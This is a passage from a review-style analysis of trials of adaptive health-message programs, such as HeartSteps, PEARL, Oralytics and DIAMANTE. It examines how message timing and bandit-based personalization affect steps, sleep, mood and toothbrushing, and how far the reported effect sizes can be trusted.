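The averages combine gains after weeks when interns had done poorly with losses after weeks when they had done well. Activity notifications added 165 steps a day after a week of 5,625 steps a day, but reduced the daily count by 60 after a week of 12,100. Sleep notifications added 8 minutes a night for interns who had been sleeping 5 hours and reduced sleep by 5 minutes for those who had been sleeping 8. Notifications raised mood by 0.19 points after a week averaging 3 and lowered it by 0.12 after a week averaging 9, on a scale where the typical intern scored about 7.

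The harm after good weeks is less certain than the benefit after bad ones. These figures come from fitting a straight line. When NeCamp and colleagues allowed a curve, the effects on steps and sleep after good weeks were close to zero instead of negative. The result for steps also depended on how they filled in missing data.

The study's notifications alternated between tips, which used no personal data, and "life insights", which summarized the intern's own records, such as average sleep since the internship began. There was minor evidence that the tips did more for steps and sleep. This isn't a clean test of personal data, because the tips also suggested something to do, while the insights left interns to work that out. But the comparison gives no sign that showing interns their own data made the messages more effective.

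### Fading with repetition

In HeartSteps, the effect fell quickly. Qian and colleagues estimate that a suggestion of either kind raised steps by 66% on the first day and by 16% midway through the six weeks. Their model assumes a steady decline, so the estimated effect reaches zero in the fifth week and then turns negative. The negative estimates probably result more from that assumption than from the suggestions. Yu and Qian, whose model allowed the effect to follow a curve, also found the largest effects early in the study.

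The other trials vary more. The table lists the number of messages per day next to the change in their effect, because people might tire of frequent messages sooner. The HeartSteps figure accounts for times when people were unavailable.

| Trial and outcome | Messages per day | Effect at first | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| HeartSteps, steps in 30 minutes | 2.4 | +66% on day 1 | +16% after three weeks |
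| VALENTINE, Fitbit users, steps in an hour | 0.9 | +17% in days 1–30 | None detected |
| VALENTINE, Apple Watch users, steps in an hour | 0.9 | +10% in days 1–30 | +1% in days 31–120, +6% in days 121–182 |
| myBPmyLife, app use in an hour | 1.0 | Largest at the start | Smaller, but still detectable at the end |
| Drink Less, opening the app in an hour | 0.6 | 3.8 times as likely on day 1 | No detectable change in 30 days |
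| Intern Health Study, weekly steps, sleep and mood | 0.5 in message weeks | Small | No strong evidence of change in 26 weeks |

HeartSteps sent the most messages and had the steepest fall. The Intern Health Study sent few, and its interns went 16 weeks on average before seeing the same notification twice. So frequency and repetition may well matter, but they don't explain everything, because VALENTINE's Fitbit users stopped responding even though they received less than one text a day, drawn from a library of 284.

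The late recovery of the effect among Apple Watch users is the most awkward exception. It could be chance, because the interval's lower bound is zero and the researchers made six comparisons across two devices and three periods. It could also be real, because patients were completing rehabilitation in the last two months, and a text may do more for someone who no longer has regular supervised sessions.

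Drink Less is a weak exception because its estimate of how the effect changed over time is imprecise. The estimated effect shrank by 0.7% a day, but the uncertainty interval runs from a fall of 2.5% a day, which would halve the effect over the month, to a rise of 1.2% a day, which would increase it by about 40%. The interval does exclude the fade of about 9% a day that the researchers had assumed when they planned the trial.

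The number of extra openings can also fall while the ratio stays steady. By day 23, two thirds of the people in this part of the trial had stopped using the app for at least a week. If the chance of opening the app without a notification fell from 6% to 2% over the month, and a notification still multiplied that chance by 3.5, the gain from a notification would drop from 15 percentage points to 5.

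Even where an effect clearly fades, the cause is uncertain. People may stop noticing the messages, or, as Golbus and colleagues suggest for the salt messages, they may have learned what the app had to teach and no longer need to look things up. The second would be a success, but both would appear as a shrinking effect in a micro-randomized trial, because a message makes no difference to someone who ignores it or to someone who now walks every lunchtime anyway. Telling them apart requires a control group that never got the program. In myBPmyLife, people with the program were still walking more than the control group after six months.

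## Does choosing the right moment make a message work better?

A message with a small average effect could still work very well at a few moments. Designers have three main ideas about which moments those are, each requiring different data: when a person needs help, when a person is receptive, and when the behaviour is about to happen.

To send a message at a moment of need, a program has to detect a state such as stress or low mood, either by asking the person or by measuring the body. *Sense2Stop* (Battalio, Conroy and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial that uses body measurements to detect stress in people quitting smoking. A chest band records heart activity and breathing, a band on each wrist records movement, and phone software classifies each minute as probably stressed or probably not.

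Receptivity depends partly on whether someone is free to look at a message. A phone can estimate this from their location, movement and calendar, and from which earlier messages they answered.

A program has to predict when a behaviour will happen in order to send a message just before it. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses data from a toothbrush. The toothbrush records each brushing but uploads the data only when its owner puts it back on the charger, so the program can't tell when brushing starts and instead predicts the time from earlier days.

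People may not be most receptive to a message when they most need it. Battalio and colleagues expect stress to make a smoker more likely to relapse and also less able to take in a suggestion. If they are right, only an experiment can show whether need or receptivity matters more in choosing when to send a message.

### Morning, midday or late afternoon

The simplest kind of timing uses only the time of day, and the trial analysed in *Personalizing digital mental health* tested it. The trial was part of StayWell, a 60-day text-message program for coping with stress. Every day, the program made two random draws for each of 373 adults. One picked among seven equally likely options: no message, or a tip from one of six categories based on cognitive behavioural therapy and a related therapy. The other picked the time window: 9 a.m. to noon, noon to 3 p.m., or 3 to 6 p.m. Three hours later, the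 program asked for a mood rating from 1 to 9.

None of the six kinds of tip had a detectable effect when averaged over the three windows. The estimated gains ranged from 0.007 to 0.053 points. The 95% confidence intervals implied by the standard errors rule out an average gain above 0.16 points, or 0.08 standard deviations, for any kind of tip.

People rated their mood 0.086 points higher (p = .030), less than 0.05 standard deviations, when the program had drawn the late-afternoon window. The paper's abstract describes afternoon messages as "more effective", but this is a difference in mood between times of day, not in the messages' effects. The ratings came three hours later, so this group rated their mood in the evening, when they may have felt a little better anyway. A time of day that lifts mood equally with and without a message adds nothing to the covariance that measures the value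 of timing.

There is weaker evidence that timing did change the messages' effect. Tips about finding enjoyable things to do (p = .040) and tips about looking after the body through exercise, food and sleep (p = .034) helped mood less when they arrived in the late afternoon. Both kinds of tip suggest activities, and people may have little time left to do them by then.

The effect of the tips also depended on people's health. Tips about building a sense of mastery and about relationships improved mood in the morning among people who described their health as poor or fair, about a quarter of the sample. The same tips had less effect on people in better health (p = .005 and .011).

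The main article gives p-values for these differences but not their sizes. A very rough estimate, based on the precision of the average effects, is a quarter of a point on the nine-point scale (0.15 standard deviations) for the late-afternoon differences and 0.3 or 0.4 points for the differences by health. These would be large compared with the average effects, but estimates selected for statistical significance tend to be too high.

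These four results may also be flukes. The researchers checked six kinds of tip against health, financial need, day of the study and time window, which makes at least 24 comparisons. We would expect one or two p-values below .05 by chance alone, and none of the four results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The pattern held when the researchers kept only people with at least 50 days of data and ratings that arrived within five hours. This is mildly reassuring, but the check reuses most of the same data, and the message people got may have affected how quickly they replied.

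The full StayWell trial, with 1,121 people, also included a group whose tips were chosen and timed by a learning algorithm. Depression scores fell by about a quarter over the 60 days, with no significant difference between this group, the group that got random tips and a control group that got none. As in PEARL, timing and content changed together, but the result at least suggests that timing offered no large gains that the algorithm could easily find.

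### When someone needs help

In the Intern Health Study, notifications helped more after bad weeks than after good ones, which gives some support to the idea of sending help when people need it. But moods and urges change much faster than from week to week, so a program that reacts within minutes should in theory do better.

*Promoting Psychological Resilience and Well-Being in Youth* (Wierzba, Schick and colleagues, 2026) looked for such an effect in AI4U, a German program for people aged 14 to 25. Its app asked participants up to six times a day how they felt, and often followed the questions with a short exercise, such as counting breaths or writing down a joyful moment. The analysis combines three trials with 170 people, who started 6,667 exercises.

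On average, starting an exercise made no detectable difference to how people felt when they answered the next set of questions, nearly three hours later. For positive feelings, the estimated difference was 0.00 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.04).

Wierzba and colleagues expected the exercises to help most when people felt bad. The results leaned that way for negative feelings, but for stress and positive feelings, the exercises looked slightly better for people who were already calm or cheerful. In all three cases, the difference between a good moment and a bad one was only about 0.1 standard deviations.

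This analysis does compare moments, but participants chose whether to start an exercise. Someone who skips one because of an upcoming exam may have a worse afternoon anyway than someone with ten quiet minutes to do it, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for this difference.

AI4U did randomize how the program chose an exercise. *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth* (Rauschenberg, Schirmbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of the three trials. After a participant answered the questions, a random draw determined whether an algorithm or a lottery would choose the exercise. The algorithm was a neural network trained on that participant's own answers and retrained every night. It simulated about a day of future answers for each possible exercise, then gave exercises with better forecasts a higher chance of being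 chosen.

Among the 42 people in the analysis, the algorithm's choices raised agreement with the statement "I can handle all the difficulties that I may encounter" by 0.147 points on the seven-point scale (0.004 to 0.290), or roughly 0.1 standard deviations. There was no evidence of a benefit for positive or negative feelings. This is weak evidence, because only one of the three outcomes showed a benefit and that result barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

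This trial also provides evidence about content rather than timing, because the exercise arrived straight after the questions under both rules. It does not show that the algorithm matched exercises to people, because the algorithm may have learned which exercises were better for most participants. Rauschenberg and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which the trial could not rule out because no arm gave everyone the single best exercise.

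Sense2Stop has a much better design for testing moments of need. For ten days after 75 smokers tried to quit, the program randomized messages separately for stressed and unstressed minutes. It sent an average of two and a half to three messages a day, each suggesting one of three stress-management apps. The researchers planned to compare the chance of being stressed over the next two hours with and without a message, and then test whether messages helped more when sent during stress. Smoking in the same two hours was a secondary outcome.

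The trial ended in August 2019, according to its registration as reproduced by Syfrah, but there seems to be no published result for the messages. So the most direct test of sensed need doesn't yet provide evidence for or against the idea.

Sensing stress in daily life is difficult. *Dynamic models of stress-smoking responses based on high-frequency sensor data* uses Sense2Stop's recordings from the three days before people quit smoking, and only 45 of the 75 participants had enough usable sensor data. An AI system that adapts to bodily signals would have the same gaps in its data unless its users wore the sensors more diligently.

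Other trials described as just-in-time don't compare moments. Takeuchi, Ishizawa and colleagues (2024), in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers*, measured the sleep of 182 workers with a wristband for two weeks. They then ran a micro-randomized trial with 81 of these workers, mostly ones whose sleep had been irregular. Each day, a worker had a 50% chance of getting feedback based on the previous nights' sleep. The feedback lengthened sleep by up to 40 minutes (p = .01), and the effect lasted up to seven days.

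Forty minutes is much more than the 8 minutes that sleep notifications added for the Intern Health Study's shortest sleepers, although it is the largest increase the researchers observed, not an average. The 40 minutes comes from comparing feedback with no feedback, so it shows that a message based on personal data can change behaviour, but not that one evening was better than another for sending it. If the effect lasts a week, the choice of day probably matters little.

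*An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention* describes a larger trial, which tested Quit Sense, an app that helps smokers learn which situations make them want to smoke and supports them in those situations. Six months later, 11.5% of the people invited to use the app (12 people) had verifiably stayed off cigarettes, compared with 2.9% (3 people) of those who got only a link to the usual health-service website. The difference is promising, but it rests on few people and, as in the previous study, reflects the whole program rather than its timing alone.

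### When someone is likely to respond

Studies of receptivity usually try to predict whether a person will answer a notification. *Transformers for prompt-level EMA non-response prediction* (2021) tries to predict which questionnaires African American smokers would leave unanswered over two weeks, from four days before they quit to ten days after. Some questionnaires came at random times, and others came when sensors detected stress or smoking. The models focused on what people had said about their mood and surroundings in earlier questionnaires. A program could use such predictions to avoid sending messages that would probably go unread.

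Time of day alone may be a poor guide to when people will respond. Participants in the AI4U trials completed 44% of their questionnaires, and Wierzba and colleagues found no significant effect of time of day on completion. But participants chose the hours when the app could send questionnaires, so they had probably already excluded the worst times.

Knowing when people respond is useful because they have to see a message to be persuaded by it. But a response is much weaker evidence of persuasion than a change in behaviour, as the salt messages in myBPmyLife and the exercises in AI4U showed. AI4U participants started an exercise after about half of the questionnaires they completed, a rate most app developers would consider excellent, but they felt no different a few hours later.

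Choosing moments by response rate can make a program worse. In a hypothetical example, 60% of people open a message at lunchtime and 30% open one in the evening. At lunchtime, 20% take a walk without a message and 22% with one. In the evening, 2% walk without a message and 6% with one. An algorithm that maximizes openings will choose lunchtime, although the evening message produces twice as many additional walks.

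Measuring behaviour alone doesn't remove the problem, because an algorithm that picked the time with the most walks would also choose lunchtime. It has to pick the time when a message adds the most walks compared with sending nothing.

### When the behaviour is about to happen

Toothbrushing is a good test case for anticipation, because most people do it at roughly regular times. In an earlier trial by the group behind the toothbrushing study, 69 people had a chance of receiving a message every morning and evening for 70 days. The messages arrived at the times participants had said they usually brushed. Gullapalli and colleagues found that participants brushed before the message arrived on 47.6% of the 1,808 mornings and evenings with both a message and a brushing.

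The researchers compared schedules by their "coverage". Of the mornings and evenings when someone brushed, this is the share when they did so within a set number of hours after the scheduled message time. The times participants had given achieved an average coverage of 42.5% with a three-hour limit, but only 18% with a one-hour limit.

The new method predicts each person's next brushing time from past ones and sends the message somewhat earlier, leaving a wider margin when the prediction is uncertain:

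message time = predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty

Here α sets how strongly the program avoids sending messages too late. When applied to the old data, the program raised three-hour coverage to 52.4%. Some of that gain doesn't require learning, since moving everyone's message about an hour earlier raised coverage by 4 percentage points. People with very irregular routines benefited little, and for one participant used as an example, the adaptive times were worse than the fixed ones.

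The group is now using the method in a new trial. Among the first 20 people to finish, three-hour coverage was 58.8% with the method and 48.8% with the times they had given at the start. Coverage showed no statistically significant improvement with limits shorter than three hours.

These are real improvements in alignment, but they do not show that anyone brushed better or more often. Coverage counts scheduled times whether or not the program sent a message, so it could rise by 10 points in a trial that sent no messages.

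To estimate roughly how much better timing might help, suppose a message works only if brushing follows within three hours, and works equally well whenever it does. Raising the share of messages that meet this condition from 48.8% to 58.8% would then increase the average effect per message by about a fifth. That increase would be valuable if the effect were large, but would add little to a very small effect. The true gain could be lower if messages that arrive after brushing influence the next session, or higher if messages work best in the last few minutes before brushing.

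The new trial is unlikely to settle whether better timing makes the messages more persuasive, because everyone in its treatment group gets adaptive times. Researchers would have to randomize people between fixed and adaptive times, send both groups the same number of messages, and compare how they brush.

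## What does adapting the message and the time to each person add over sending them at random?

In the first month of PEARL, the largest trial to compare the two, letting a learning algorithm choose the messages and times added 218 steps a day over choosing them at random, or about two minutes of walking at a normal pace. In the second month, the gain over random selection was 147 steps a day, which could be due to chance.

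PEARL, like HeartSteps II, used a contextual bandit algorithm. Contextual bandits are the simplest methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards.

### One cycle of learning

Oralytics, the toothbrushing trial in which Gullapalli and colleagues found that nearly half of the messages arrived after people had brushed, used such an algorithm. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe how it worked. The trial recruited 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, and the algorithm decided every morning and evening whether to send each of them an encouraging message. One cycle went like this:

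1. State: the algorithm takes in whether it is morning or evening, how well the person brushed over the past week, how many messages they got that week, and whether they opened the app the day before.
2. Action: it estimates how much a message would improve brushing in that state and how uncertain the estimate is. From these it calculates a probability of sending, and a random draw decides.
3. Reward: the toothbrush records the seconds of brushing, minus any seconds of pressing too hard, up to a maximum of 180. The program subtracts a penalty if the message risked wearing the person out.
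4. Update: every Sunday morning, the algorithm re-estimates the effects from all participants' data and uses the new estimates for the coming week.

Step 2 uses posterior sampling, which in its basic form sends a message with a probability equal to the chance, given the data so far, that the message helps. Suppose, to simplify, that there is only one state and that the algorithm starts with an estimated effect of zero seconds, give or take 20. After 50 evenings with a message and 50 without, people have brushed for an average of 12 seconds longer on the evenings with one. Brushing time varies a lot (the Oralytics algorithm assumed a standard deviation of about 62 seconds), so this difference has a standard error of about 12 seconds. Combining it with the starting estimate gives an estimated effect of 8.6 seconds with a standard deviation of 10.6. The chance that the effect is positive is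 then 79%, so the algorithm would send a message on 79% of such evenings.

With more data, the probability of sending a message would normally approach 0 or 1. Oralytics uses a smoothed version of the rule that keeps it between 0.2 and 0.8. The algorithm therefore keeps comparing sending a message with sending none, which helps it detect when people change and lets researchers estimate effects afterwards.

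The limits on sending probabilities also reduce the benefit. If a program could perfectly separate the better half of moments from the worse half, sending with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of 1 and 0 would capture only 60% of the possible gain, according to the covariance formula for the value of timing. A trial with such limits therefore somewhat understates what the same algorithm could achieve once experimentation was no longer needed.

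A contextual bandit optimizes only the reward that follows the current action, so on its own it wouldn't account for annoyance that a message causes next week. The penalty in step 3 roughly corrects for this. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a design in which one penalty applies to people who already brush well, averaging more than 111 seconds, and who have recently had messages at more than half of their decision points. Another applies to anyone who has had them at more than 80%. If the penalty were 10 seconds, a message that added 8 seconds of brushing would count as a loss.

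The team had to set the limits on message frequency by judgment, because its earlier brushing data came from people who got no messages and couldn't be used to estimate how quickly people tire of them. About three quarters of the time in the trial, people had received messages at 45% or less of their recent decision points. If the trial kept the original thresholds, the penalties for frequent messaging rarely applied.

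People also did not always receive the messages the algorithm selected. The app updated its schedule only when the user opened it. People who ignored the app stayed on their last schedule, which was random after the first two weeks, so their messages were less adapted than those of more engaged users.

Some of these systems also malfunctioned. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Oralytics algorithm crashed twice and that some participants got blank schedules early on. In MiWaves, a program for reducing cannabis use, a mix-up over who was still in the trial led the system to give some participants a decision meant for someone else.

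Every Oralytics participant had the same algorithm, so the trial can't show whether learning beats random sending.

### PEARL

*A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) compared adapting the message and the time to each person with choosing them at random. The team, mostly from Google, which owns Fitbit, randomized 13,463 American Fitbit users who said they walked fewer than 8,000 steps a day. For 60 days, one group got no messages, and the other three got one message a day from the same library, at 6 a.m. or 3 p.m. Those three groups differed only in how the program chose the message and the time.

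The messages covered six themes, such as planning and the benefits of exercise, so the program had 12 combinations of theme and time to choose from. It then picked a message at random from the chosen theme. This is fairly coarse personalization, since nobody got a message written for them.

For the first group that received messages, the program chose the theme and time at random. For the second, it used an entrance survey about what kept people from being active, and was more likely to choose themes that matched a person's barriers. It also favoured the time of day the person preferred.

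For the third group, the program used a contextual bandit. Each night, a model predicted how the person's steps over the next 24 hours would compare with their usual level under each of the 12 actions. Its inputs included the person's age, weight, survey answers, recent steps, recent messages, and ratings of those messages. The program chose the action with the highest predicted steps 70 or 80% of the time and otherwise chose one of the 12 at random.

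The table shows differences between groups in how much daily step counts changed from the month before the trial, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Only four of the six comparisons at two months were primary, meaning the researchers chose them in advance as the trial's main test.

| Comparison | Month 1 | Month 2 | Adjusted p, primary comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
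| Random vs. no messages | +78 (−79 to 234) | +63 (−102 to 228) | .602 |
| Survey-based vs. no messages | +58 (−97 to 212) | +75 (−87 to 237) | Not primary |
| Learned vs. no messages | +296 (140 to 452) | +210 (46 to 374) | Not primary |
| Survey-based vs. random | −20 (−172 to 132) | +12 (−148 to 172) | .883 |
| Learned vs. random | +218 (64 to 372) | +147 (−15 to 309) | .195 |
| Learned vs. survey-based | +238 (86 to 390) | +135 (−25 to 295) | .195 |

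The evidence that learned messages outperformed random ones in the first month is fairly solid. The p-value was .005, and it would stay below .05 even after a strict correction for all six comparisons that month. But none of the four primary comparisons was significant at two months. By then the advantage over random messages may have disappeared, or it may have been as large as 300 steps.

The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted the study in August 2026. In the accepted version's abstract, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) give the same step figures and conclude that the adaptive approach outperformed static rules. That conclusion is true of the first month. For the second month, they report only the comparison with no messages, which was significant (p = .01) but was not a primary comparison.

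In the first month, learned messages added an estimated 218 more steps a day than random ones, about 4% of the 5,618 steps a day that people averaged before the trial. In the second month, the advantage was under 3%. Random messages added an estimated 78 steps a day in the first month compared with no messages, so learning accounted for nearly three quarters of the total gain that month. This split is very uncertain because the true effect of random messages could be anything from zero to more than 200 steps.

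The group without messages also walked about 430 more steps a day in the first month than before the trial. Spring weather may have contributed, and some people may have joined after an unusually inactive month. If everyone had received the algorithm's messages, a before-and-after comparison would have made the algorithm appear to add about 660 steps a day, three times its advantage over random messages.

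### Why did the survey not help?

Messages chosen using people's survey answers about their own barriers did no better than random ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that a one-time survey misses later changes in people's circumstances. The survey-based group also got the most messages about opportunities in people's surroundings, the type users rated worst. Those messages often assumed that people had pavements or stairs nearby.

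The trial was also a weak test of survey-based personalization. Each theme's chance of selection was proportional to a barrier score, which was 5 minus the person's rating on a five-point scale. Someone who rated one theme 2 and the other five themes 4 would have barrier scores of 3 for the first and 1 for each of the others. They would get the theme that matched their main barrier on 3 days in 8, compared with 1 in 6 at random. Sending that theme every day might have worked better, but it might also have annoyed people sooner.

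An exit survey, completed by only about 28% of participants, gives some idea of whether people noticed the adaptation. Among respondents, 37% in the learned group rated the messages' customization and relevance favourably, compared with 27% in the random group and 25% in the survey-based group. However, 11% of respondents in the group that had received no messages also rated them favourably, which suggests that such ratings are a poor measure of how personal a message really is.

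### How far can we trust PEARL's estimate?

The analysis covers 7,711 people, 57% of those randomized (the preprint gives 68%). Some exclusions are harmless, such as leaving out people who turned out to have walked more than 8,000 steps a day before the trial. But the analysis also required at least seven days with 500 or more steps in each month, and the messages could have influenced who kept wearing the tracker. The share of people analysed was similar in the random group (57%) and the learned group (59%), which is reassuring, though the kinds of people analysed could still differ between the two groups. The share was lower in the group without messages (55%), which also had the most withdrawals.

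The preprint's baseline figures contradict each other. The text gives an average of 5,618 steps a day, but a table of the same 7,711 people gives about 7,200, with a standard deviation of about 3,000. The table's figures are impossible if everyone walked fewer than 8,000 steps, because the standard deviation could be at most about 2,400. The table may show step counts for everyone who enrolled. The discrepancy probably doesn't affect the comparisons between groups, but it is a reason to be cautious about percentages.

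Random exploration, by contrast, tends to lower the measured advantage, because on 20 to 30% of days people in the learned group got a random choice, just like the random group. If a day's message affected only that day's steps, always following the best forecast would have raised the two-month advantage from 147 steps to between 184 and 210. The gain would be smaller if the algorithm needed those random choices to keep its forecasts accurate.

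A larger problem is that PEARL, like the AI4U trial, had no group in which everyone got the single best policy, such as the most effective theme and time. Its algorithm's gains may therefore have come mainly from learning what works for most people.

Lee and colleagues mention that the algorithm learned preferences shared across the population, and some evidence supports this. Compared with the random group, the learned group got about 10% more messages about people's ability to be active and 7% more afternoon messages. The messages about ability also got some of the best ratings.

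These shifts look too small to explain the whole advantage. Even if 10% means ten in every hundred messages, each of those ten would need to add about 2,200 steps to raise the group's average by 218. But the averages may hide larger shifts, because the algorithm favoured different themes at different stages of the trial. The true advantage may also be well below 218 steps.

The algorithm's estimated advantage fell by a third from the first month to the second. If it had mainly been learning about individuals, its advantage should have grown as their data accumulated. The fall fits with learning that carries over between people, because participants joined over several months and the algorithm could use earlier participants' data from the day each later participant joined. However, the fall could also be due to chance or to people tiring of the messages.

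In a second analysis, Lee and colleagues modeled how daily steps changed over time. They estimated that, at the very start, the learned group took 208 more steps a day than the group without messages (74 to 342). The estimated change in this gap was −0.6 steps a day, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.2. They describe the effect as sustained, but over 60 days the gap could have closed almost completely or grown by more than 100 steps.

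Lee and colleagues also list the inputs that most influenced the algorithm, including earlier step counts, body weight and age. The list doesn't show who benefits from which message, because past steps help to predict future steps whatever the program sends.

### A larger gain in a smaller trial

DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression, found a much larger gain. Aguilera (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, analysed 168 people in three groups. One group got only a weekly question about mood. The other two could also get two texts a day, one with feedback on their steps and one to motivate them. The program chose the texts at random for one of these groups. For the other, a contextual bandit chose the texts and picked among four times of day to send them.

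Daily steps rose by 19% in the adaptive group, 1.6% in the random group and 3.9% in the group that got only the weekly question. Each day, the adaptive group's daily step count grew by 3.3 steps more than the random group's (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.9), which adds up to a difference of about 550 steps a day after 24 weeks.

However, the groups ended with almost the same step counts. According to the fitted model, the adaptive group rose from 3,197 to about 3,800 steps, the random group from 3,698 to about 3,760, and the third group from 3,480 to about 3,620. The adaptive group could easily have started lower by chance, but people who join when they are walking less than usual may recover without help. This seems especially likely in a trial that recruited during the pandemic.

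The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well. The model let activity levels differ from person to person but assumed the same trend for everyone within a group. People's activity drifts up or down over six months for many reasons, and with about 55 people per group, a few large drifts could noticeably change a group's average trend.

The adaptive group also got more messages. Both texting groups had "no message" as an option, and the table shows how often the program chose it.

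| | Random group | Adaptive group |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback message | 19.5% | 6.0% |
| No motivational message | 24.3% | 9.3% |
| Average texts per day | 1.56 | 1.85 |

The algorithm sent about 18% more texts than the random program, so the two groups differed in the number of texts as well as in how they were chosen. The extra texts alone are unlikely to explain the result, because each would have had to add nearly 2,000 steps, and the random group did no better than people who got no daily texts. But they make it impossible to attribute the whole difference to better choices.

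Step counts came from people's phones, and the researchers gave no instructions on how to carry them. More frequent feedback on steps might have led people in the adaptive group to carry their phones more often, which would raise the count even if they walked no further. That group also had the fewest days of missing data, an average of 14 compared with 20 in the random group.

The advantage over random texts was clear only among the 63 people recruited through clinics. Among the 105 recruited online, the adaptive group's steps rose by 12%, but its trend did not differ significantly from those of the other two groups. PEARL's estimate is smaller, but it is the better estimate of what learning adds because it comes from 46 times as many people and from groups that got the same number of messages.

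Other trials of learning algorithms are even less useful for answering this question because they didn't compare adapted messages with random ones. In REINFORCE, a six-month trial summarized by Lee and colleagues, 60 people with diabetes got either no texts or daily texts chosen by an algorithm to help them take their medication. The algorithm varied features such as whether the wording was positive or negative and whether it mentioned loved ones. A difference between the groups would combine the effect of getting any text with the effect of choosing it well. An earlier trial with 27 diabetes patients compared daily adaptive messages with a fixed weekly reminder, so the groups also differed in how often they got messages.

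### Did the algorithm adapt to individuals?

Even without that comparison group, researchers can still examine what an algorithm learned. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to do this for two later HeartSteps trials. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (Meng, Dempsey and colleagues, 2025) describes these trials, which lasted 90 and 270 days and recruited people with newly diagnosed high blood pressure. Only the walking suggestions adapted to people's responses. For the messages about long sitting, the program tried to spread about 1.5 a day evenly across the times when people were sedentary.

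Unlike Oralytics, HeartSteps ran a separate bandit for each person. Each bandit sent a suggestion with the minimum probability of 0.2 unless a benefit was more likely than not. As the evidence of a benefit grew, the probability rose to a maximum of 0.8.

The algorithm's forecasts can look personalized by luck. Its random draws determine which data it collects, and a few active half hours after early suggestions can tilt its forecasts for a long time. This could explain why some users' forecasts looked clearly personalized. One user's forecasts were positive for every situation after the first few days. Another's were mostly positive when recent activity at that time of day had been steady and mostly negative when it had varied.

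Ghosh and colleagues measured how often luck produces such patterns. They fitted a model of how each user responded to suggestions, then removed the effect being tested, for example by setting the benefit of every suggestion to zero. They then reran the algorithm 500 times on each simulated user. Any pattern in these reruns had to come from luck. If more users showed the pattern in the real trial than in the reruns, the algorithm had probably learned something real.

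The results were mixed. Of 63 users with enough data, 18 had forecasts that pointed in the same direction at least 90% of the time, but about a fifth of the simulated trials had at least as many such users. Seventeen of these 18 had consistently positive forecasts, which was more than in any simulated trial. So the algorithm had apparently learned that suggestions helped these 17 people in nearly all situations.

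It had also learned to distinguish between some situations:

- Steadiness of recent activity: the forecasts consistently depended on this for 39 of 60 users, more than in any simulated trial.
- Location: they consistently depended on whether the person was at home or work for 7 of 12 users, again more than in any simulated trial.
- Use of the app: they consistently depended on this for only 4 of 43 users, fewer than luck alone would typically produce. The designers had expected app use to matter.

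Ghosh and colleagues count all real learning of this kind as personalization, including learning that suggestions nearly always help a particular user. But much of what is learned could work as a rule for everyone. Among the 39 users whose predicted benefit depended on how steady their activity had been, most had a larger predicted benefit when it had been steady. A program could apply that rule from the first day using a person's recent step counts, without first learning how that person responds to messages.

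The test also can't show that the algorithm made anyone walk more. It depends on the algorithm's simple model of people's responses being correct, and it compares real forecasts with simulated ones instead of comparing people who had the algorithm with people who got random suggestions.

Trella and colleagues applied the same test to 16 situations in Oralytics, with similarly mixed results. The algorithm had apparently learned that messages worked in the evening for people who had been brushing badly, had received few messages and had not opened the app the day before. It had also learned that messages did not work in the morning for people who brushed well, had received more messages and had opened the app. In a third situation, a morning after a week of bad brushing, the forecasts rose over the trial as if the algorithm were learning, but the rise was probably due to chance.

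A simulation based on the Oralytics data compared the shared model that the trial used with an algorithm that learned separately about each person. People averaged 69.7 seconds of good brushing per decision point with the shared model and 69.4 seconds with separate learning. The simulation assumed that messages never make anyone brush less, which left separate learning with less to gain. Separate learning also had very little data for each person. One participant provides only 70 evenings, and even if half of them came with a message, the estimated effect for that person would have a standard error of about 15 seconds, which is too imprecise to be much help in choosing when to send messages, even on the last day of the trial.

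## What size of effect is realistic, and why do many reviews report more?

PEARL's gain of 218 steps a day over random messages is much smaller than the effects some reviews report for just-in-time programs. *Just-in-the-Moment Adaptive Interventions (JITAI)* (2019), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 33 studies, reports an average standardized effect of 1.65 compared with people on a waiting list and 0.89 compared with treatments that didn't adapt. If outcomes are normally distributed, an effect of 0.89 means the average person in an adaptive program did better than 81% of people in a non-adaptive one.

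If people's usual daily step counts have a standard deviation of 2,000, a reasonable guess for a group in which nobody walks more than 8,000, an effect of 0.89 would be about 1,800 extra steps a day. By comparison, the upper end of PEARL's confidence interval for the first month is 372 extra steps.

### The pooled effects

*Using a complexity science approach to evaluate the effectiveness* (2023) pooled 21 effects of just-in-time programs, from 592 participants, and found a medium effect of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.22). A newer review of mental health programs, *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr, 2025), compared treated people with control groups in 22 studies and found a much smaller effect of 0.15 (0.05 to 0.26). The review rated the certainty of this evidence as low, the second-lowest of four levels in GRADE, a standard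 rating system.

Researchers have long studied tailored health messages, and the effects they report are mostly small. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of printed materials with 58,454 participants and found a correlation of .074 between getting tailored material and changing behaviour. For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a standardized effect of about 0.15 (2r/√(1 − r²), where r = .074).

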